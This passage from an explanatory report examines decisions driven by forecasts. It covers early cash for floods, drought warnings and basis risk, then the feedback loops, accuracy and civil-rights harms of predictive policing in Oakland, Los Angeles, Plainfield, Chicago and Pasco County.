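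An earlier randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria, by Balana and colleagues (2023), also compared cash sent on a forecast with cash sent after a flood. Christian and colleagues describe their trial as the first on floods to collect data on families both before and after the late group received its money. Without the earlier data, a trial could miss a benefit that lasts only until the late payment arrives.

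Other programmes have had similar results. Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* summarises two reviews from 2025, one of which covers 16 quantitative studies by WFP. Both found that early aid consistently improved families' access to food. Early action also often returned 1.5 to 2 times as much per dollar as aid after a disaster, but the studies used such different methods to calculate this that the figures are hard to compare. One of the reviews found no study that followed families for more than six months.

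### Floods that came, and families already on the list

The 2020 comparison and the trial in Nepal and Bangladesh measured what early cash does for families who are about to be flooded or have just been flooded. Because the flood came in each case, neither study measured the effects of a false alarm, when families receive the same payment but the river stays low.

The trial also removed one of the main advantages of waiting. WFP normally checks which households a flood affected before paying them, but in the trial it chose all the recipients beforehand, including those it paid late. Water entered the homes of only 47% of the surveyed families in Nepal and 39% in Bangladesh. If WFP had waited and paid only the families in Bangladesh whose homes flooded, the same budget would have given each of them about two and a half times as much. The floods also did other harm. In Nepal, 79% of the families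 reported damage to their farms, and in Bangladesh, 88% reported harm to their health. But the trial can't show whether early aid to a rough list of recipients does more good than late aid to a more accurate one, and Christian and colleagues leave that question to future research.

The missing quantity for a decision about timing is D, the extra cost of acting in vain. The first section's threshold for acting now instead of waiting for confirmation was (C + D) / (C + D + (e − e′)L), where e − e′ is the effectiveness lost by waiting. Suppose that C is 10, L is 100 and D is 5, as before, and that paying early prevents only an extra 5% of the loss. The threshold is then 15/20, or 75%, a probability that few forecasts reach several days ahead.

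Cash is unusual because a poor family can use it even if no flood comes. If a payment that costs 10 is worth 7 to a family that stays dry, D is −7 and a false alarm wastes only 3. The threshold falls to 3/8, or about 38%. Whether to pay cash on weak forecasts therefore depends heavily on what the money is worth to families who were never flooded. Agencies could measure this by randomly choosing which villages to pay early at every activation and surveying those villages whether or not the flood arrives. This argument would not apply to evacuation, because a family gains nothing by leaving home when no flood comes.

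### Paying for a trigger that never fires

In Turkana, Kenya, an eight-person team from the International Rescue Committee spent six months preparing to pay families ahead of a drought or flood. Labeille and Kirby (2026) report in *The Price of Preparedness* that the team registered 1,300 households and watched the government's forecasts, but the indicator never reached the threshold for payment, so the team paid no one. The programme cost about $112,000.

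The table in the first section lists this as worthy inaction with a cost of zero, which leaves out the cost of being ready. Suppose readiness costs $112,000 every season and the threshold is reached in one season out of five. Preparation would then cost $560,000 per payout, or about $430 per household, which is several times what families received in Nepal.

The real figure should be lower, since a team can reuse much of its register and its agreements. Spreading the cost over more households makes an even larger difference. Across the 89,560 households that WFP paid in Bangladesh in 2024, $112,000 comes to $1.25 each. A small pilot in a place where disasters are rare is about the most expensive way to prepare. Labeille and Kirby describe a cheaper programme that starts spending only when a long-range forecast shows a likely hazard, similar to Bangladesh's readiness stage.

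One quiet season can't show whether the money in Turkana was wasted or was a reasonable premium for the option to act, just as a year without a fire can't show that fire insurance was a mistake. But any estimate of the return on early action should include the cost of readiness. The UN's humanitarian office estimates that each dollar spent on early action could yield up to $7 in avoided losses and other benefits. If that return comes only when the disaster does, and three in four activations are in vain, the average falls to at most $1.75, before subtracting the cost of staying ready in quiet years.

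### A drought warning in Zimbabwe

Some farmers in southern Africa planted less in the 1997–98 season because forecasters expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, to bring drought. The regional forecast for Zimbabwe from January to March gave a 50% chance of below-normal rain, 35% of near-normal rain and 15% of above-normal rain. Each category covers about a third of past years, so a dry season was about one and a half times as likely as usual, but the chance was still only even.

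Lyon and Mason (2007), in *The 1997-98 summer rainfall season in southern Africa. Part I*, found that widespread dry conditions did not develop across the region. In Zimbabwe, however, rainfall was 70 to 75% of average, with a very dry December and heavy rain in January, according to Orlove and Tosteson (1999) in *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts Based on El Niño*. The drought was milder than the one in 1991–92, and much milder than people had been led to expect from what the media called the event of the century.

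Smallholders on communal land planted 20 to 30% less than usual, partly because banks, fearing default, refused them credit. Their yields also fell by about 40%, which Orlove and Tosteson attribute to hardier but less productive varieties and lower spending on inputs. If that figure is per hectare, these farmers harvested less than half their usual crop. The poor harvest would have made the forecast look right, although some of the shortfall came from people's response to it. Many farmers blamed the forecast for their losses, and Orlove and Tosteson thought the experience might have made them less willing to heed the next one.

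Large commercial farms acted on the same warnings by planting early, switching to drought-tolerant crops and storing fodder, and they suffered little damage. These steps lose a farmer some money in a wet year but still leave a crop. A farmer who leaves a field unplanted loses its whole harvest and can't reverse the decision once the planting season has passed. The official advice also favoured early planting, hardy varieties and saving water, and some smallholders who followed it had adequate yields. Commercial farmers had more money and better access to information, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two strategies. Still, a 50% forecast can justify changing what to plant without justifying planting much less.

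Zimbabwe had made the opposite mistake six years earlier. From March 1991, several agencies warned that grain stocks were low, but the government kept exporting. When drought came, it spent $340 million to import as much grain as it had sold for about a quarter of that. Donor aid prevented a famine. The warnings at first concerned stocks, because forecasters did not agree until September that an El Niño was under way. Even without a drought forecast, the government was gambling on good rain when it exported the last reserves.

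### Bad luck or a bad model

After a false alarm or a missed disaster, people want to know whether the system failed. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) distinguishes two types of basis risk, an insurance term for the mismatch between the action a scheme takes and the action people needed. Type I basis risk comes from the uncertainty of a single event. Even if a forecast is right to give a 75% chance of a flood, no flood will come in one in four such cases. Type II basis risk comes from error in the model, for example when floods given a 75% chance come only half the time.

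Any scheme that acts early will make Type I errors, and a well-chosen threshold already allows for the losses they cause. Type II error is the poor calibration described in the first section. A scheme with this error may lose money or lives on average, even if its staff follow the rules carefully.

Malawi's drought of 2016 is an example of the second type. Malawi had insurance from African Risk Capacity, which pays when a model estimates that a drought has occurred. The insurance failed to trigger, and Thompson and Gibbins link the failure to inappropriate data about what farmers had planted, which better luck with the weather would not have corrected. Zimbabwe's forecast of 1997 is harder to classify, because a 50% chance of a dry season is compatible with almost any season that follows.

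A few activations are rarely enough to tell a sound model from a bad one. Suppose a trigger should be right 75% of the time, and two of its first four activations are in vain. A sound model would do that badly or worse about 26% of the time, and a model that is right only half the time would do so about 69% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of a bad model. If 10 of 20 activations were in vain, the evidence would be strong, because a sound model would do that badly or worse only about 1.4% of the time. But a trigger that fires once every five years would take a century to reach 20 activations.

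The practical alternative is to run the forecasting model over past years and compare its output with what happened, as Hassan did for the Jamuna. One practitioner interviewed by Thompson and Gibbins adjusted thresholds until they produced the intended number of activations, because the model's own estimates of how rare an event was were unreliable. This adjustment corrects how often the scheme acts, but it does not guarantee that the scheme acts in the right years.

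Changing a trigger after every visible failure can make a sound trigger worse if a failure was only bad luck, even though the change is tempting and may reassure donors. Each change also restarts the record that would have shown whether the trigger worked. Thompson and Gibbins argue that technical trust should come from a long period of consistent operation.

Bad luck also matters less to an insurer than to a village. An insurer with many contracts can average out Type I errors and needs to worry mainly about Type II, but a village can't offset this year's missed flood against a correct payout in another country. Thompson and Gibbins therefore suggest graded triggers, similar to Bangladesh's two stages, and a reserve of ordinary relief for disasters that the forecast misses.

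Graded payouts also help when measurements are uncertain. In 2014 a catastrophe bond, which pays a government when a disaster meets set conditions, paid Mexico nothing after Hurricane Odile. A year later it paid a reduced sum after Hurricane Patricia. In both cases the payout depended on the storm's central pressure, and an amateur storm chaser's readings significantly influenced the official estimate. If the payout had risen gradually as the pressure fell, a small error in the estimate would have changed the payout only slightly.

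### Forecasts that nobody tested for the decision

A trigger also sets how much confidence in the forecast an agency gives up to gain time. For some hazards, the forecast becomes good enough only after it is too late to act. Thompson and Gibbins say this was mostly true of tropical cyclones until recently. Agencies can make early action possible by working faster, accepting more false alarms or getting better forecasts.

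To choose between these options, an agency has to know how accurate its forecast is at each lead time, for the event and place that matter to it. Thompson and Gibbins found that schemes do not routinely test this. Staff often lack the time or training, so they pick available forecasts from providers with a good reputation. This finding rests on only three interviews and one survey reply. The full study had six interviews and 28 survey replies, which Thompson and Gibbins do not consider representative. But the finding is consistent with the mismatch between modelled and measured river flows in Bangladesh, described in the previous section.

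Weather services test their forecasts mainly for average performance on variables such as temperature and rainfall, but an aid agency needs to know how often a warning of extreme rain in one valley, five days ahead, turns out to be correct. The two can differ greatly. A common measure, root-mean-square error, penalises large misses so heavily that a model can score well by forecasting smooth, moderate weather and rarely predicting extremes. The same concern applies to AI weather models, which Thompson and Gibbins see as promising but harder to inspect.

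Researchers have begun to test decision rules on past disasters. In *Confidence-Sensitive Anticipatory Responses to Cyclone Kenneth*, Bradley, Frigg and Meltzer (2026) studied the cyclone that struck Mozambique in April 2019. They worked out when a decision-support tool would have raised alerts and compared the results with the alerts and actions of the time. The tool uses an ensemble, a set of models or model runs that may disagree, and accounts for how much uncertainty its user will tolerate. The researchers conclude that even moderately cautious users could have acted earlier, which might have reduced the damage considerably.

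Cyclone Kenneth did strike, so an earlier alert could only look better. A tool that issued an alert for every storm in the Mozambique Channel would also have passed the test. To learn whether the tool is worth using, researchers would also have to run it on storms that weakened or turned away and count how often it would have caused needless evacuations.

### A correct forecast and too little money

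In 2026 El Niño was forecast correctly, but most of the money to prepare for it came late. On 18 June, with a strong El Niño on the way, FAO and WFP asked donors for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 high-risk countries. FAO's *Bracing for El Niño* presented the appeal as a way to scale up early action. The newsletter article *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the agencies had received about $40 million, a fifth of the total, by 25 September. CERF, the UN's emergency fund, released more than $50 million for 11 countries on 21 October. The UN's relief chief called the following two weeks the critical window to act.

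The appeal had no trigger, so each donor could decide for itself how likely the drought was and whether somebody else would pay. Donors had behaved the same way over Somalia in 2011, and a better forecast would not have changed that. Labeille and Kirby report that less than 0.5% of humanitarian funding goes out before a shock. In 2024 a group of donors and aid agencies called for raising that share to at least 5%.

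Honduras did have a trigger, backed by $4 million from CERF. The forecast met its conditions in March, which released the money to protect up to 65,000 people. The spring crop then failed almost completely across the country's dry region. In September, with the second crop failing too, the UN and its partners appealed for another $60 million to help 538,000 people. The early plan had covered at most about 12% of them. Roberts says the plan did what its designers intended, but for only a small fraction of those in need. A more accurate forecast or a better threshold would not have helped the other 88%, because nobody had set aside money for them.

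## Police patrols sent by crime forecasts

Officers find some crimes only by being there to see them, so a forecast that decides where they patrol also affects which crimes they record. Those records feed the next forecast, creating the data feedback described in the first section. By contrast, paying families downstream doesn't change whether a river gauge records a flood. Patrols may also deter crime, in which case a correct forecast will look like a false alarm.

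The American company PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known forecasts of this kind. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the version that Los Angeles police tried between 2011 and 2013. The software divided each police division into squares 150 metres wide, about the size of a city block. Every morning it took in the past year's reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. It used the type, place and time of each crime and nothing about the people involved. It then estimated a crime rate for each square, with a formula borrowed from models of earthquake aftershocks:

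rate = μ + the sum of θωe^(−ωt) over past crimes in the square

Here μ is the square's background rate and t is the number of days since a past crime. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary there adds θω = 0.01, which doubles the rate to 0.02. A week later, half the increase has gone.

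Officers received a printed map of the 20 squares with the highest rates for their shift. Commanders told them to "get in the box" whenever they had time between calls and let them decide what to do there. The average visit lasted 20 minutes. In the first section's terms, C is small, so even a weak forecast might justify a visit. D, the extra loss from acting in vain, is also small if the officer only drives through. It is much larger if the officer stops or arrests somebody they would otherwise have left alone.

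### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police department's drug records to see where it would have sent police to look for drug crime on each day of 2011.

To judge the result, they needed a measure of drug use that did not come from the police, so they applied people's answers about their drug use in a national health survey to a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents with the same demographic make-up as Oakland. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as in the rest of the city. Most residents of those neighbourhoods are non-white and on low incomes.

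The algorithm flagged the same neighbourhoods. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

Lum and Isaac then simulated the feedback by adding 20% to the recorded crime count wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and feeding the new counts back into it. Its forecasts placed most drug crime, with increasing confidence, in the areas it had already chosen.

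The study simulated the deployment. No officers patrolled using these maps, and the extra 20% was an assumption about what they would have found. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigates technology, notes that the study did not involve any of PredPol's actual predictions.

PredPol also did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, Lum answers that drugs were the only crime for which a survey could be used to check police records. Another objection is that people do not always use drugs at home, where the estimate places them. Lum replies that about 65% of the records concerned possession, not dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. These are reasonable answers about drugs, but the 200-fold gap can't be applied to burglary, which victims usually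 discover themselves.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces the loop to a model simple enough to solve. An urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their one patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the crime record, so a district with more recorded crime is more likely to get the next patrol.

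Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to A and 11% of its visits to B. If patrols matched crime, B would get 11 out of every 21, or 52.4%. To keep the arithmetic short, let the police make 1,000 visits in each round, starting with an even split, and divide the next 1,000 according to the crimes found in the latest round alone. On average this happens:

| Round | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
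|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

The second round is correct. The error starts in the third, when the police treat the 58 crimes found in B as a sign of more crime there, although they found some of them only because they visited B more often. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth in every round. By round 50 almost no patrols go to A, which still has 48% of the crime.

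Ensign and colleagues prove that an urn with these rates ends up sending every patrol to B. The speed depends on how long the police keep old records. If the urn keeps every ball, A's record has to grow a thousandfold before B gets even two-thirds of the patrols. Real systems discard old records sooner. PredPol used one year of data in Los Angeles, and in the paper's simulations each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Those simulations used two Oakland districts with 609 and 379 past drug incidents. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

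The urn also fails when the two districts have the same crime rate, because nothing then moves the record towards an even split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final division of patrols is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379 balls, it would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first district, making an imbalance left by past policing permanent.

### Reports from residents, and a correction

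Most burglary victims call the police regardless of where the patrols are. In the urn model, a crime reported by a resident adds a ball for the district where it happened, even if the patrol spent that day in the other district. If reported crimes and crimes found by patrols count equally, and residents report at the true rates, B's share of patrols settles at 53.6% by the paper's formula, close to the correct 52.4%. Even if reports have a tenth of the total weight, B's share settles at about 62% instead of 100%.

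Reports therefore greatly weaken the loop but don't remove it, and the remaining error grows with the difference in crime rates. For the two Oakland districts, with equal weights, the formula gives the first about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. Reports can also skew the forecast without any loop. According to a 2019 federal survey cited by The Markup, only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. If residents of one district trust the police less and report crimes half as often, that district will get too few patrols, however well the forecast handles the crimes that officers find.

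Ensign and colleagues remove the loop by having the police draw a second ball whenever a patrol finds a crime. They add the crime to the record only if the second ball is the other colour. In round 10 of the table, B's 702 patrols found 77 crimes. The second ball is A's colour 29.8% of the time, so about 23 of those crimes enter the record. A's 298 patrols found 30 crimes, of which about 21 enter the record. B's share of the new record is 23 out of 44, which brings its patrols back to the correct 52.4%. The more often police visit a district, the less each crime they find there counts. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

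The police can filter the records before they reach the software, so they don't need to know how the software works. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input in 300 simulated years of Oakland drug policing, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct split. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle around that split.

The filter should apply only to crimes that officers found, so each record has to show whether the source was an officer or a resident. Many records may not show this, and the crime reports that The Markup later obtained from Plainfield, New Jersey, did not. The filter also requires every place to have some chance of a visit, because no weighting can recover crimes from places where nobody looked. In the urn model, the patrol goes to a district picked at random, in proportion to its recorded crime, but PredPol's map always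 listed the top 20 squares. An AI agent that learns from what it finds on its own searches would likewise need to log how likely it was to look in each place, and to search occasionally where it expects to find nothing.

### The trials in Los Angeles

The urn model assumes that patrols do not affect how much crime happens. The police hoped patrols would reduce crime, and Mohler and colleagues tested this in three divisions of the Los Angeles force. On each of 510 days, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately produced maps with the same number of squares. A random draw decided which map the officers received. The two kinds of map looked identical, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

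The researchers also measured accuracy on maps that no officer saw, so that patrols could not have deterred the predicted crimes. They did this in the Southwest division of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, England. The table shows the percentage of the target crimes that happened inside the chosen squares.

| | Algorithm | Analyst | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
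| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm clearly beat the analysts, perhaps partly because it used a whole year of crimes, while the Los Angeles analysts mostly followed the past week's. Of the algorithm's squares, 62% were still on the map 30 days later. A simple count of the past year's crimes in each square would have been harder to beat than the analysts were.

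The evidence that the forecasts reduced crime is weaker. On days with the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. By the paper's figures, each of these crimes costs society between $3,800 and $11,400, so preventing one with 17 hours of patrol would be well worth the expense. The analysts' maps were associated with a 3.5% drop, which was not statistically significant.

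However, the random draw determined only which map officers received, not how long they spent in the squares. Mohler and colleagues suggest that the length of a stop depended on when the next call came in. On a quiet day, officers would have had more time for the squares and fewer crimes to record, even if their patrols deterred nobody.

Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem and shows almost no difference in recorded crime. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In Southwest, they recorded 981 on the 117 algorithm days and 986 on the 117 analyst days. The trial was too small to detect an advantage of a few per cent, so the algorithm may still have been somewhat better. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, describes the 7.4% as a significant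 reduction compared with the analysts' patrols, but the figure in the paper is relative to having no patrols in the squares at all.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) mainly examines who was arrested during the same trial. Neither the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested nor the total number of arrests in each division differed significantly between days when patrols used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler concede that the data can't show that the algorithm's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did.

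Inside the squares, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's (326 against 169, adjusted for the number of days). Arrests per reported crime were about the same or lower, so the increase was probably due to more crime in the algorithm's squares. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analyst's squares and 76% in the algorithm's. There were too few arrests to tell whether this difference was real or due to chance.

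The study compares the algorithm with the analysts, so it would find no difference if both sent officers disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods. It also counts only arrests, which make up 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge both limits but think it unlikely that stops and searches rose without arrests rising too.

Both papers have authors with ties to PredPol. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that Brantingham and Mohler were founders and directors of the company. The two also worked on the 2015 trial, along with a Los Angeles police commander, the head of analysis at Kent Police and three other researchers who held PredPol stock. The random assignment of maps limits how far these interests could have affected the results, and the caveat about the 7.4% went against those interests. Still, an independent team should repeat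 the trial before any police force relies on its results.

The Oakland and Los Angeles studies conflict less than they seem to. Brantingham and colleagues argue that the Los Angeles system learned from crimes that the public reports, so any loop would lead patrols to places where people call for help. They add that pessimism may be warranted if a system learns from arrests, or from crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. Drug possession, which Lum and Isaac studied, is such a crime. Lum replies that reports are biased too, because some communities call the police more readily than others. The urn model supports both arguments, because reports prevent most of the runaway feedback in it but do not correct their own bias.

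### Forecasts that nobody followed in Plainfield

In 2018 the police in Plainfield bought PredPol's crime predictions but hardly used them. Each prediction named a type of crime, a shift and a box about 150 metres wide. Officials told The Markup that whenever an officer did enter a predicted box, it was a coincidence. For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup's journalists checked 23,760 predictions, covering almost ten months, against the city's crime reports. They left out the 129 cases in which officers had entered the box, because the visits might have deterred crimes, and tested accuracy on the remaining 23,631.

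Of the 5,722 remaining predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) matched a reported crime. The rate for burglary was 0.1%. The Markup concludes that the software did slightly better than random guessing.

Any forecaster making this many predictions would have had a low hit rate. The software made 10,141 burglary predictions in a period with 116 reported burglaries. Even if each burglary had fallen inside one predicted box, the hit rate would have been only 1.1%. On the same assumption, the highest possible rate for robbery and assault was 2.4%.

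The share of crimes that the forecasts correctly predicted is more informative: 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the relevant types, or 10%. The algorithm in Maidstone beat the analyst with almost the same figure, and The Markup's test was stricter in one respect because the type of crime also had to match. Whether 10% is good depends on how much of the city the boxes covered and how well a simpler method would have done. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had dropped the software, wrote in 2019 that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. If they were right, even accurate forecasts added little to what officers could predict themselves.

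A low hit rate matters when deciding whether to send a patrol. Mohler and colleagues put the cost of a burglary to society at $6,676. At Plainfield's rate of 0.1%, a visit that was certain to prevent any burglary in the box would save about $7 on average, less than an officer's pay for 20 minutes. The value could be higher, because a visit may deter other crimes, and 18% of the predictions coincided with a reported crime of some kind. The cost of the visit could also be close to zero if the officer had nothing else to do.

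Plainfield provides no evidence on whether patrols deter crime. Officers entered 81 of the boxes predicted for burglary, robbery or assault, and nobody reported a matching crime in any of them. But at the rates for unvisited boxes, we would expect about 0.3 matches, so zero was the most likely result even if the visits had no effect.

A police force could measure deterrence by having the software choose 40 boxes per shift and sending officers to a random 20. Crime in the other 20 would provide an estimate of what happens without patrols, since every box was equally likely to get a visit. The force should compare only crimes that residents report, because officers who spend more time in a box will find more offences there, and counting those could hide a real fall in crime.

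### Where crime forecasts stand in 2026

Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023. According to The Markup, SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product, but did not buy the forecasting model's code. That product, ResourceRouter, assigns patrols for each shift and beat. Police in South Bend use it, according to SoundThinking, as do police in Worcester, Massachusetts, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department*.

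SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter FAQs* promise that the product will not model crimes "largely susceptible to enforcement bias". If the company leaves out drug possession and similar offences, it removes many of the records that cause the feedback loop in the urn model. Police forces can't tell from this promise alone which crimes the company considers susceptible, or how much of the remaining data comes from patrols.

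Opinion in the United States has moved away from both early enthusiasm and outright rejection. In July 2026 R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* called the results of forecasting mixed but promising, and described it at its best as an extension of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on small areas with a lot of crime. The evidence for hot spots policing is among the strongest in criminology, and the method doesn't require a daily forecast. In a Philadelphia experiment that Mohler and colleagues describe, police ranked places by crimes over the previous three years and kept the list fixed. Areas with foot patrols for 16 hours a day, five days a week, had 23% fewer crimes than the comparison areas. Any new forecasting product should have to do better than a fixed list like that one.

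Britain is expanding its use of crime forecasts. In February 2025 Amnesty International UK reported that 32 British police forces had used systems that forecast or profile crime by area, and it has since campaigned for a ban. In August 2025, however, the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a real-time crime map of England and Wales, to be running by 2030, with £4 million for prototypes due in April 2026. A national centre called PoliceAI followed in June 2026, but its main aims are faster investigations and less paperwork, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026).

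The planned map differs from PredPol's in its data and its targets. It is meant to combine records from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders, so it will use data about individuals as well as places. It will also cover knife crime and antisocial behaviour. Victims report stabbings, but police find many knives by searching people, so records of knife carrying partly reflect where officers chose to search. If the map is trained on those records without a correction like the one Ensign and colleagues propose, it could send officers back to the same streets through the same feedback as in the urn model.

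## Police forecasts about named people in Chicago and Florida

From 2012 to 2019, Chicago police forecast which people would be involved in shootings. When officers act on a wrong forecast about a person, that person may face repeated visits at home or harsher charges after a later arrest. By comparison, sending a patrol to the wrong block usually wastes 20 minutes.

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List estimated a person's risk of being murdered from two numbers (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions put into practice*). The first was how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims. The second was how many homicide victims they were linked to through a shared acquaintance. The model used five years of data and gave recent arrests more weight, and the estimated risk rose faster than the number of links. For people with many links, the estimate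 reached thousands of times the general public's risk, so the developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology capped it at 500 times.

Police headquarters adjusted the ranking using its own intelligence and sent 426 names to the city's 22 districts in March 2013. Bangladesh's flood trigger specified both a threshold and an action, but Chicago's list came with no particular action, and headquarters gave commanders little guidance on how to use it. Seven districts sent officers to contact the people listed, usually at home. Ten told officers to approach them if they noticed them, and five did some of both. The model also predicted who might become a victim, yet the department treated the people on the list as "persons of interest".

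### Shootings and arrests after the list

Saunders and colleagues wanted to test the list with a random draw, but the police were not willing. District quotas and staff discretion had left many people with similar scores off the list, so the researchers could still build a comparison group. They drew it from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted it so that it closely matched the listed people in age, race, arrests and earlier police contact. They then followed both groups for a year.

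| Outcome within a year | Listed people relative to similar unlisted people | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 times as likely | No |
| Victim of murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| At least one police contact card | 1.48 | Yes |

The study found no sign that the list protected the people on it, but the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 60% in their risk of being shot to a rise of about 75%. Citywide homicides had begun to decline before the list came out. They dropped by about four a month when it did, but the researchers found drops at least as large when they entered false start dates from the previous autumn and winter.

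The result for shooting arrests rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and it was one of five measures of gun violence that the researchers tested, so chance could explain it. The police suggested another explanation: officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped solve crimes, but it would also have created data feedback. A listed person who shot somebody would have been more likely to be caught than an unlisted shooter, so arrest records would make the list look more accurate than it was.

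Three of the 426 listed people (0.7%) died by homicide that year. That was about twice the rate among other people with links to victims, and more than a hundred times the rate among residents with no criminal record. The model had therefore found people in real danger, but it also flagged 423 people who were not killed and missed 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is much better, partly because shootings are more common than murders, but most of the 400 were still not involved.

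### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

By July 2018 the police had given scores to 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in a four-year period received a score, even if the arrest was for a minor offence. People who had been shot but never arrested received no score because the police had no identification number for victims. The later model used more information, including a person's age at their latest arrest, how many times they had been shot, and their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. It counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction.

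The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, even when people stayed out of trouble or were arrested again. Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95%, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were gang members.

Every sworn officer could look up the scores. From March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports, which other agencies could read, and the police sometimes sent them to prosecutors. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five of the model. When RAND, the research organisation where Saunders and colleagues worked, published its evaluation of the first version, the police announced that they were already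 using the fifth.

### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff of Pasco County, near Tampa, Florida, tied his list to a much more definite action. *Targeted*, a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), reports that a computer scored people on their criminal records every three months, and analysts then chose about 100 "prolific offenders". People gained points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Their scores also rose if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim.

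Deputies then repeatedly visited the people on the list. In five years the programme targeted almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18, and deputies made more than 12,500 checks. They went to the home of one 15-year-old at least 21 times in about five months. His only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend almost a year before he was listed, and he already had a probation officer.

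If families would not cooperate, deputies looked for minor violations such as long grass or missing house numbers. A former deputy summed up his instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." One mother received a $2,500 fine for keeping five chickens. When two teenagers refused to come out of a house where one of them was smoking, deputies arrested the father, Robert Jones. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

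The visits could also give deputies more reason to visit again. An arrest during a check added points to that person's score, and deputies recorded what they learned about relatives and friends. Staying out of trouble did not reliably end the checks. Deputies told a family friend of one young woman that they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years", although she had gone nine months without an arrest since leaving prison.

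The sheriff's office defended the programme by citing a fall in burglaries, larcenies and car thefts since 2011. McGrory and Bedi found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount in the seven largest neighbouring police areas, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. In its reply, which the Tampa Bay Times published as *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, the office argued that the regional decline showed that a widely used approach was working. But four of the neighbouring forces told the newspaper that they did not use algorithms to choose priority offenders. The fall in Pasco is therefore weak evidence that the list reduced property crime.

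Four residents, including Jones, sued in March 2021. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, the judge dismissed their equal protection claim but let other constitutional claims continue. The case ended in December 2024, shortly before trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the four received $105,000, and the sheriff agreed not to resume the programme or adopt a substantially similar one. The court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

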